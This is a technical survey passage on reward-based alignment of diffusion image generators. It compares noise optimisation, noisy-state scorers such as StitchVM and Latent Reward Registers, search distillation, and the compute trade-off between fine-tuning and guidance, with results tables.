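Noise optimisation can produce images that ordinary sampling almost never would. When Tang and colleagues optimised an image of a "black duck" for brightness, the duck turned white within 50 updates. They attribute such failures to noise unlike the noise the model was trained on. An array of zeros, for example, has the highest probability density under a Gaussian, but a sampler would practically never draw anything close to it. DNO therefore penalises noise when the mean or covariance of small pieces of it would be improbable for real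 Gaussian noise.

*MIRA* argues that controlling the noise is not enough, because similar noises can produce very different images. In the two-outcome example, starting values just above and just below 0 lead to different outcomes. The paper's method, also called MIRA, instead penalises the KL divergence between the images generated from the optimised noise and those generated from the original noise.

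That divergence is too hard to compute, so MIRA substitutes

Σ σ_t² (‖s_orig‖² − ‖s_new‖²),

where σ_t² is the sampler's variance at each step, and s_orig and s_new are the model's scores along the original run and the new one. This is a rough substitute. Two very different runs can have the same total and incur no penalty, and the expression can be negative, which a KL divergence cannot. The paper leaves a formal analysis of its accuracy to future work.

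The penalty nevertheless seems to help. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward. MIRA's images were also closer to the pretrained model's ordinary images, with a measured distance of 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred MIRA's images only 55.75% of the time.

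MIRA's advantage over selection is less clear. With equal running time and the aesthetic score as the reward, MIRA won 58% of comparisons with FK steering, 53% with best-of-50 and 38% with DAS. The test had only 45 prompts, too few to establish a difference between MIRA and any of the three methods. When the reward was brightness or darkness, MIRA won between 73% and 82% of comparisons with the selection methods. Very bright or dark images are rare in ordinary sampling, so selection has few good candidates to choose from.

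### Three senses of per-step assessment

The claim that alignment needs an assessment at every step can mean three different things:

- The method scores the unfinished sample itself, with a preview, a rollout or a noisy-state scorer.
- The method scores the finished sample and passes the result back to the sampler's steps, either as a number or as a gradient.
- The method computes a training loss at many noise levels, even if the only judgement behind it concerns a finished sample.

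Training with only the value of the final reward can have much the same effect as training with its gradient. Zheng and colleagues show this for Flow-GRPO when several next states are sampled from the same state. Each next state contains a different random noise array, and averaging these arrays, weighted by the final rewards, estimates the gradient of the final reward at that step. The estimate is noisier than the gradient from backpropagation but does not require a differentiable reward.

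The table classifies the main methods by these three senses.

| Method | Family | Scores unfinished samples | Passes a final score back to the sampler's steps | Computes a training loss at many noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Training | No | Yes, as a number | Yes |
| DenseGRPO, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | Training | Yes, by lookahead | No, each step receives its own gain | Yes |
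| PPO with a latent critic | Training | Yes, with the critic | Yes, minus the critic's value | Yes |
| ReFL | Training | Yes, with a preview | No | Late steps only |
| DRaFT, AlignProp | Training | No | Yes, as a gradient | No |
| Adjoint matching | Training | No | Yes, as a gradient | Yes |
| SPO, LPO | Training | Yes, with a noisy-state scorer | No | Yes |
| Diffusion-DPO, DiffusionNFT | Training | No | No | Yes |
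| Best-of-N | Inference | No | No | No |
| DPS, VaLoP | Inference | Yes, as a gradient | No | Only for VaLoP's scorer |
| FK steering, SVDD, CoDe, TRAILMIX | Inference | Yes | No | Only if they use a learned scorer |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | Inference | Yes, from finished descendants | Yes, up the tree | No |
| DNO, MIRA, DTO | Inference | No | Yes, as a gradient | No |

### What an explicit score can add

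Alignment requires only a way to judge finished samples. Best-of-N, for example, only selects among them. A method that changes how the model or sampler behaves at a particular noise level also needs a training signal or gradient at that level, but a judgement of the finished sample can provide it.

DenseGRPO's results with one-step previews showed that a poor score for an unfinished sample can be worse than no score. Lee and colleagues found something similar with reward gradients. In two fine-tuning methods that used the gradient at a preview, they replaced it with the gradient at the finished image, without backpropagating through the denoising steps. Both methods then gained more reward per GPU-hour, and more reward for the same departure from the pretrained model.

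An accurate score for unfinished samples could still save a lot of computation. DiffusionNFT generates 1,152 finished images per batch, so its GenEval run would need more than a million if each iteration used one batch. DNO takes as long to produce one image as ordinary sampling takes to produce about 320. A noisy-state scorer could replace some of these full rollouts by judging samples partway through. The next section examines this idea by combining DiffusionNFT with StitchVM.

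Scoring unfinished samples also lets a sampler drop weak candidates partway through, which is impossible for a method that scores only finished images.

The third possible benefit is finer credit assignment. Accurate values would reveal a bad early step in a single run, whereas Flow-GRPO has to average over many runs. DiffusionNFT doesn't have to assign credit to the sampler's steps, but it still has to average over many finished samples to learn which direction is better at high noise.

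## One scorer for training and sampling, and combinations of the two

A noisy-state scorer takes the same input during fine-tuning as during sampling, so a developer can train one scorer and use it for both. Researchers have done this with StitchVM, Latent Reward Registers, DRM and the latent critic. Other methods combine training-time and inference-time alignment more directly, for example by searching for good samples and then training the generator to produce them.

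### StitchVM in sampling

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* tests its scorer in two sampling methods and two training methods. In DPS, the scorer's gradient at z_t replaces the gradient of the preview's reward, so the sampler no longer backpropagates through the decoder and the whole denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2 as the reward, the time per image fell from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 GB. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.335 to 0.348, and ImageReward, which was not used for guidance, rose from 0.96 to 1.22.

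The larger version of the model benefited less. Sampling became 2.3 times as fast, rather than 3.2 times, and PickScore fell slightly, from 23.31 to 23.13, although HPSv2 and ImageReward still rose. The researchers chose each method's guidance strength using the same scores they report, and they did not measure GenEval for DPS. In Kim's later experiment, the model scored lower on GenEval with StitchVM guidance than without guidance.

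StitchVM adds a second round of selection to FK steering. At each of roughly the first 40% of the steps, every particle draws two possible next states and keeps the one that StitchVM scores higher. FK resampling then continues as usual. Scoring an extra proposal requires running only the first few blocks of the diffusion model and the remaining layers of the reward model, whereas a preview requires a full denoiser pass and a decoder pass. The table shows results with four particles and HPSv2 as the reward.

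| Model | Score | One image | Best-of-4 | FK steering | FK steering with StitchVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2 | 0.282 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.303 |
| | GenEval | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | HPSv2 | 0.293 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.310 |
| | GenEval | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2 | 0.301 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.318 |
| | GenEval | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

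The improvement is clear only on the Medium model. On the two larger models, the lead over best-of-4 is two or three points on GenEval, and on Large, best-of-4 has the higher ImageReward score (1.24 against 1.20). Weak baselines may explain part of the gain on Medium. Choosing the best of four images by HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.002 on Medium, compared with 0.015 on Large, perhaps because stochastic sampling lowered the quality of the individual images.

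Always keeping the better of two proposals also adds up to strong selection. By the formula used earlier for greedy search, each choice adds 0.19 to the KL divergence from the pretrained model, so sixteen steps add 3.1, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. The particle weights do not correct for these choices, so the population no longer approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

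On FLUX.1-dev, eight particles with six proposals each used a third less compute than ordinary FK steering with 14 particles to reach the same HPSv2 score. A scorer built on the Medium model could also steer the Large one, because the two share a latent space. With HPSv2 as the reward, the Medium scorer raised GenEval to 0.72, compared with 0.70 for a scorer built on Large. With CLIP as the reward, the Medium scorer gave a lower ImageReward than the Large one, at 1.10 compared with 1.20.

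### StitchVM in training

DRaFT normally finishes each image and backpropagates the reward through the last few denoising steps. With StitchVM, it instead stops each ten-step run at a random point between steps 3 and 7, scores the unfinished sample and backpropagates from there, so the early steps also receive a gradient. ReFL also stops runs partway, but it scores a preview of the finished image, so it has to stop at late steps.

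The next table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512×512. The training reward was the sum of HPSv2 and DFN-CLIP, a stronger version of CLIP. Flow-GRPO-Fast is a faster variant of Flow-GRPO.

| Method | GPU-hours | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 122.2 | 0.348 | 1.44 | 22.77 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT-1 | 128.1 | 0.308 | 0.89 | 22.65 | 0.53 |
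| DRaFT-1 with StitchVM | 94.8 | 0.348 | 1.47 | 23.06 | 0.69 |
| DRaFT-3 | 128.0 | 0.329 | 1.36 | 21.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT-3 with StitchVM | 100.3 | 0.347 | 1.47 | 23.13 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionNFT | 191.5 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 22.98 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 84.7 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 23.06 | 0.68 |

These scores come from sampling without classifier-free guidance, so they are not comparable with the FK steering results above. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the pretrained model scores only about 0.20 on GenEval without guidance, so even DRaFT-1 improved the score considerably.

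StitchVM improved the quality of DRaFT's results but only made DiffusionNFT faster. This makes sense because DRaFT-1 lacks a direct training signal at high noise, while DiffusionNFT already has one at every noise level and needs only a faster way to get it.

For DiffusionNFT, each run stops between steps 12 and 17 of 25, at a noise level τ. StitchVM's score of z_τ takes the place of the final reward. Training then adds further noise to z_τ instead of to a finished image:

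z_t = ((1 − t)/(1 − τ)) z_τ + s ε, where s² = t² − ((1 − t)/(1 − τ))² τ².

The training target is the rate at which z_t changes with t while z_τ and ε stay fixed. For an exact generator, averaging this target over all z_τ compatible with z_t gives the ordinary velocity, so stopping early does not bias the target.

Replacing the reward of one finished image with the plain value of z_τ also leaves the average update unchanged, apart from the effect of clipping, and removes some randomness. With an exact scorer, the shortened method would therefore learn the same direction as DiffusionNFT at every noise level above τ. Below τ it has no training signal, and the model changes there only because it uses the same weights at all noise levels.

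StitchVM's scores are approximate. It was trained on dataset images and stays fixed while the generator changes, so its errors could grow during the generator's training. Results also depended on the stopping point. Stopping between steps 2 and 12 gave consistently worse results, as one would expect if scores at high noise are less informative. Stopping between steps 20 and 25 was competitive on some scores but less stable.

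The GPU-hours in the table exclude scorer training. If DFN-CLIP takes about 10 GPU-hours to stitch, as HPSv2 and CLIP do, training the two scorers would bring the total for DiffusionNFT to about 105 GPU-hours, still well below 191.5. The total for DRaFT-1 would be 115 GPU-hours, compared with 128, so the first run would lose most of the time saving but keep the better quality.

### One formula for a sampling step and a training target

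Latent Reward Registers show the connection between the two families most directly. Let ĝ be the gradient of the register score with respect to z_t, rescaled so that its root-mean-square (RMS) entry is 1. Guided sampling takes the step

z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ · v_ref(z_t, t) + κ · RMS(Δ · v_ref) · ĝ,

where v_ref is the pretrained velocity and κ sets the size of the correction relative to the ordinary step. With κ = 0.3, the correction is 30% as large as the step.

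For training, Feng and colleagues use the right-hand side of this formula as a target. The model being trained generates a run, and at each state it visits, the frozen model and the registers compute where a guided step would lead. Training then minimises the squared distance between that point and the result of the model's own step. Perfect training would give

v_θ = v_ref − κ · RMS(v_ref) · ĝ,

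so that an ordinary step of the new model equals a guided step of the old one. They call the procedure reward-gradient on-policy distillation. It does not decode images, run a reward model or backpropagate through more than one step.

The trained velocity resembles the ideal one, v − (t/(1 − t)) ∇V_t/α, but the rescaling keeps only the gradient's direction. This suits the registers, because scores trained on preference pairs have no fixed scale and their raw gradients could be too large at some noise levels. It also lets several rewards contribute equally, since their gradients are the same size when added. However, the ideal correction vanishes once the outcome is settled, while this one keeps its size, so neither training nor sampling with it targets the reward-tilted distribution. Feng and colleagues switch the correction off below t = 0.2, where it helps little and can distort details.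 When sampling, they also use a much larger κ above t = 0.8 than in the middle of the run.

The table gives the training results. MUSIQ is an automatic measure of image quality that does not depend on the reward.

| Method and training reward | HPSv3, SD3 Medium | ImageReward, SD3 Medium | MUSIQ, SD3 Medium | HPSv3, FLUX | ImageReward, FLUX | MUSIQ, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 8.55 | 1.183 | 73.2 | 9.89 | 1.142 | 72.9 |
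| ReFL, HPSv3 | 10.84 | 1.341 | 67.0 | 12.00 | 1.337 | 56.8 |
| ReFL, ImageReward | 9.69 | 1.678 | 75.0 | 9.31 | 1.293 | 62.7 |
| AlignProp, HPSv3 | 11.20 | 1.472 | 68.1 | 11.83 | 1.241 | 59.4 |
| AlignProp, ImageReward | 9.51 | 1.611 | 71.2 | 9.47 | 1.213 | 68.2 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv3 | 10.26 | 1.349 | 74.3 | 12.06 | 1.212 | 75.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, ImageReward | 9.45 | 1.297 | 74.1 | 11.13 | 1.377 | 75.7 |
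| DiffusionNFT, HPSv3 | 9.51 | 0.995 | 72.4 | 11.54 | 1.056 | 75.1 |
| DiffusionNFT, ImageReward | 9.68 | 1.221 | 74.4 | 11.50 | 1.241 | 74.1 |
| Registers, HPSv3 | 11.57 | 1.336 | 74.9 | 12.38 | 1.229 | 74.4 |
| Registers, ImageReward | 10.98 | 1.444 | 72.1 | 10.82 | 1.367 | 75.6 |
| Registers, both | 11.62 | 1.417 | 74.0 | 11.91 | 1.346 | 75.0 |

The registers gave the highest HPSv3 score on both models, without the loss of image quality that occurred when ReFL and AlignProp were trained on HPSv3. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, ReFL had the highest ImageReward score, followed by AlignProp. ReFL also had the highest MUSIQ score, by a small margin. On FLUX, Flow-GRPO scored slightly higher than the other methods on both ImageReward and MUSIQ.

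Fine-tuning with the registers reached Flow-GRPO's HPSv3 scores in 1/33 to 1/14 of the GPU-hours. That figure excludes training the registers, which used about 122,600 ranked images, slightly more than the 115,200 that each reinforcement-learning baseline generated in 100 epochs. A developer who had to generate the ranked images would lose much of the reduction in GPU-hours on the first run and recover it on later ones.

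### The same registers used for sampling

For sampling, Feng and colleagues compared the registers with DNO, which optimises the noise, and Demon, which uses search. Both DNO and Demon leave the weights unchanged and use ordinary reward models.

| Method and reward | HPSv3, SD3 Medium | ImageReward, SD3 Medium | MUSIQ, SD3 Medium | HPSv3, FLUX | ImageReward, FLUX | MUSIQ, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
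| Ordinary sampling | 8.55 | 1.183 | 73.2 | 9.89 | 1.142 | 72.9 |
| DNO, HPSv3 | 8.85 | 1.272 | 73.1 | 9.64 | 1.191 | 71.9 |
| Demon, HPSv3 | 9.09 | 1.311 | 73.0 | 9.56 | 1.209 | 68.2 |
| DNO, ImageReward | 8.19 | 1.454 | 72.3 | 9.25 | 1.350 | 69.5 |
| Demon, ImageReward | 8.90 | 1.596 | 72.5 | 9.27 | 1.501 | 68.2 |
| Registers, HPSv3 | 10.70 | 1.347 | 75.0 | 11.03 | 1.212 | 73.3 |
| Registers, ImageReward | 10.12 | 1.465 | 73.0 | 10.38 | 1.297 | 73.2 |
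| Registers, both | 10.48 | 1.413 | 74.1 | 10.80 | 1.276 | 73.5 |

The registers again scored highest on HPSv3, while Demon had the highest ImageReward scores on both models. On FLUX, DNO and Demon scored lower on HPSv3 than ordinary sampling, even when HPSv3 was their reward, so they were weak baselines there.

Both tables use the same scorer and generators, so comparing them shows how much of the effect of training can be achieved by sampling alone. With HPSv3 as the reward, guided sampling achieved 71% of the gain from training on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 46% on FLUX. With ImageReward, sampling did slightly better than training on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (1.465 against 1.444) and worse on FLUX (1.297 against 1.367). Training and sampling used different correction strengths, so these percentages depend on those settings as well as on the model family. Neither table includes a measure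 of diversity.

A control experiment confirms that the direction of the correction matters. Feng and colleagues replaced the register gradient with the direction of classifier-free guidance, keeping the size of the correction the same. The HPSv3 score fell from 10.70 to 8.50, about the same as without any correction.

Guidance with the registers is also faster than decoding a preview and scoring it with ImageReward at every step, because the registers use activations from the generator's own layers. On an H800 GPU, guidance raised the time for a 1024×1024 image on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 2.99 to 5.38 seconds, and peak memory from 16.9 to 17.6 GiB. Guiding only the 18 noisiest of the 42 steps took 4.00 seconds and kept about 80% of the gain in HPSv3. Decoding and scoring previews took 12.32 seconds.

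### Conflicting results for DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO

Feng and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO scored higher than DiffusionNFT (10.26 against 9.51) when both trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on HPSv3. In the StitchVM experiments, DiffusionNFT matched Flow-GRPO-Fast on HPSv2 and scored slightly higher on every other measure, but it took 57% more GPU time. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced DiffusionNFT, found it several times faster than Flow-GRPO.

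Differences in set-up could explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues list a six-step stochastic sampler and 100 epochs for both methods. Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT does worse when a stochastic sampler generates its training images, so the sampler probably worsened its results in Feng and colleagues' comparison. The StitchVM experiments followed the official DiffusionNFT settings, with 25 steps. They also used a different base model, different rewards and a faster variant of Flow-GRPO.

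The baselines in the registers experiment seem not to have been fully tuned. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, DiffusionNFT reached a higher HPSv3 score when trained on ImageReward than when trained on HPSv3. Flow-GRPO likewise reached a higher ImageReward score when trained on HPSv3 than when trained on ImageReward. Better-tuned baselines would probably reduce the advantage of the registers, including the saving in GPU-hours.

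### DRM and the latent critic

Zhang and colleagues use their Diffusion-based Reward Model (DRM) to compare states that share a parent. In training, their method Step-GRPO draws six possible next states from the current one, scores them with DRM and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The six states have the same noise level, so their scores can be compared even though DRM's scores have no common zero point across noise levels. In sampling, they draw and score states in the same way, then continue from the one with the highest score.

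The table shows both uses on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The times are for 512×512 images with 50 steps, and the PickScore values are on a different scale from those given earlier.

| Method | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 | 2.88 |
| Best of 2 next states at every step | 1.08 | 16.84 | 9.02 | 5.63 |
| Best of 6 next states at every step | 1.15 | 16.93 | 9.49 | 9.83 |
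| GRPO with HPSv3 as the reward | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 | – |
| GRPO with DRM as the reward | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 | – |
| Step-GRPO with DRM | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 | – |

Training with the scorer improved results more than sampling with it, especially on HPSv3. Most of the gain from training came from using DRM as the reward, since ordinary GRPO with DRM reached 10.07. Scoring individual steps mainly made learning faster, by a factor of about 3.5 in GPU-hours. That figure again excludes training the scorer, which took one epoch on 64 GPUs. Choosing among six next states took 3.4 times as long as ordinary sampling, enough time to generate three complete images, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with best-of-3.

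Liang and colleagues get their scorer, a critic, as a by-product of reinforcement learning, and its gradient can then guide the trained generator. Because the critic learned from that generator's own runs, it avoids the mismatch between dataset images and generated ones. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, critic guidance scored higher than best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-N but higher than FK-style resampling. Guiding several samples with the critic and keeping the best one gave the highest reward on both models.

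Liang and colleagues emphasise that critic guidance generates only one sample where best-of-N generates several. But each guided step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the critic, which is a modified copy of the diffusion model, so counting samples overstates the saving. Guidance also optimises for the same reward a second time, after the model has already trained on it, so it may increase over-optimisation, which cannot be detected from the target reward alone.

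### Distilling search into the weights

A search can find good samples but has to start again for every image. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, train the generator to imitate the results of its own searches. Their method, DAV, alternates between two stages:

1. **Search.** At each denoising step, the sampler draws several candidates, with gradient guidance if the reward has a gradient. It then selects among them using the rewards of their previews, and gives early previews less weight.
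2. **Distil.** Training raises the probability of every step on the paths that the search found. It minimises −Σ log p_θ(z_s | z_t) over those steps.

Distillation minimises KL(η ‖ p_θ), where η is the distribution of the search results and p_θ is the model's distribution. This divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the search found, so the model has to cover all the kinds of result. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which allows the model to miss some kinds. DAV does not need the reward's gradient, and Lee and colleagues also apply it to the design of DNA sequences.

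Even a model that covers everything the search finds can collapse if the search itself becomes narrower. Each new search starts from the latest model, so the tilting accumulates. If search and distillation were both exact, k rounds would produce a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(k r(x)/α). In the earlier example, where a good image starts with a probability of 10% and α = 0.5, that probability would rise to 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three. A variant called DAV-KL therefore adds a penalty for departing from the original model.

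The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the reward. Diversity is an average perceptual distance between images.

| Method | Sampling | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Ordinary | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | Ordinary | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | Ordinary | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS, no training | Guided selection | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
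| DAV | Ordinary | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV | Search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL | Ordinary | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV-KL | Search | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

DAS reached the same reward as DRaFT without changing the weights and with no measured loss of diversity. DAV reached a much higher reward than either, but lost some diversity. It needed no search after training, though searching again with the trained model added more than one point of reward without changing diversity. Training and sampling can thus add to each other's effect, as they did with Liang and colleagues' critic. However, ImageReward hardly changed, so the additional gain may be specific to the aesthetic score.

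### Adapting the weights during sampling

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the generator for each image. The hypernetwork takes the unfinished sample, the noise level and the prompt, and outputs LoRA weights to add to the frozen generator. One version predicts new weights at every step, another updates them only at a few key steps, and a third predicts them once at the start, which takes the least time.

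The hypernetwork trains on a reward, with preference data used to limit over-optimisation. Sampling then needs no reward model, gradient or search. Xie and colleagues considered having the network predict the correction to the score directly, but expected this to need a network as complex as the generator. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, they report images that match prompts better and are of higher quality than those from existing alignment methods.

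In principle, one fixed set of weights can suit every prompt and starting noise, although HyperAlign argues for separate weights on the grounds that it cannot. The ideal velocity depends only on z_t, t and the prompt, all of which an ordinary fine-tuned generator already receives. In practice, a small set of LoRA weights may be unable to represent the full correction, and predicting different weights for different inputs gives the model more capacity. HyperAlign still needs a training run for each reward and base model, so its requirements are closer to those of fine-tuning than of guidance.

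*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* addresses that need for repeated training by transferring the effect of fine-tuning from a weak model to a strong one at sampling time. The formula for the ideal velocity suggests why this can work. If fine-tuning a weak model succeeded, the difference between its new and old velocities would be −(t/(1 − t)) ∇V_t/α. A sampler could add this difference to the strong model's velocity:

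v = v_strong + (v_tuned − v_weak).

The pair of weak models would then act as a value gradient, without a separate scorer. The correction would be exact only if both pretrained models had the same sample distribution and latent space. A value learned from the weak model's samples could steer the strong model wrongly where their abilities differ. Each step would also need two extra passes through the weak model, so the compute saved depends on how much smaller the weak model is. A StitchVM scorer built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium steered the Large version in an experiment, which supports the assumption that values can transfer between related models.

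### When training pays for itself

By the earlier estimate, a training run takes about as much GPU time as guiding ten thousand images. The StitchVM experiments compare the scores of the two approaches on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Fine-tuning with DiffusionNFT and guidance with DPS, both using StitchVM, reached almost the same HPSv2 score (0.347 and 0.348), but the fine-tuned model had a higher ImageReward score (1.50 against 1.22).

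The 84.7 GPU-hours of fine-tuning equal about 305,000 seconds. That is enough time to guide about 18,500 images with StitchVM, at 16.5 seconds per image, or about 5,800 with ordinary DPS, at 52.8 seconds per image.

A fine-tuned model also takes time to sample, so the comparison should count only the time that guidance adds. The paper doesn't report a time for unguided sampling, but the 2.99 seconds that Feng and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a reasonable substitute. Training the scorers takes additional time: about 20 GPU-hours for the two that fine-tuning needs at 512×512, and 32 GPU-hours for the one that guidance needs at 1024×1024.

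| What the estimate includes | Break-even with StitchVM guidance | Break-even with ordinary DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning run and full time per guided image | 18,500 images | 5,800 images |
| After subtracting 3 seconds of ordinary sampling | 22,600 images | 6,100 images |
| After also adding the training of the scorers | 19,400 images | 7,600 images |

The largest uncertainty is resolution, because the fine-tuning runs used 512×512 images and the guided images were 1024×1024. Training the HPSv2 scorer took 3.2 times as long at the higher resolution. If fine-tuning slowed by the same factor, the middle row would rise to about 72,000 images for StitchVM guidance and 19,000 for DPS. The hardware may also differ, since the fine-tuning runs used GH200 GPUs and the paper does not name the GPU used for the guidance timings.

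A shared scorer reduces the compute needed for both training-time and inference-time alignment, so it does not necessarily favour either one. Without StitchVM, DiffusionNFT takes 191.5 GPU-hours and DPS takes 52.8 seconds per image, so the break-even point is about 13,800 images. With StitchVM in both, it is 22,600, so in this case the scorer sped up sampling more than training. Registers could raise the break-even point much further, since they add only 2.4 seconds per image, and at that rate 84.7 GPU-hours would guide about 128,000 images. But fine-tuning with registers also takes much less compute than Flow-GRPO, so the break-even point would be lower than 128,000.

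Whether fine-tuning saves compute depends on how many images are generated with the same reward and base model. By most of these estimates, a studio that wants 2,000 images in each of 50 styles would use less compute with guidance than by fine-tuning a separate model for each style, even though it would produce 100,000 images in total. A public service that applies one reward to millions of images would save compute by fine-tuning, and would avoid making every user wait several times as long. If the reward is still changing, a developer can start with guidance, inspect the images for signs of over-optimisation, and use the same scorer for fine-tuning once the reward has proved reliable.
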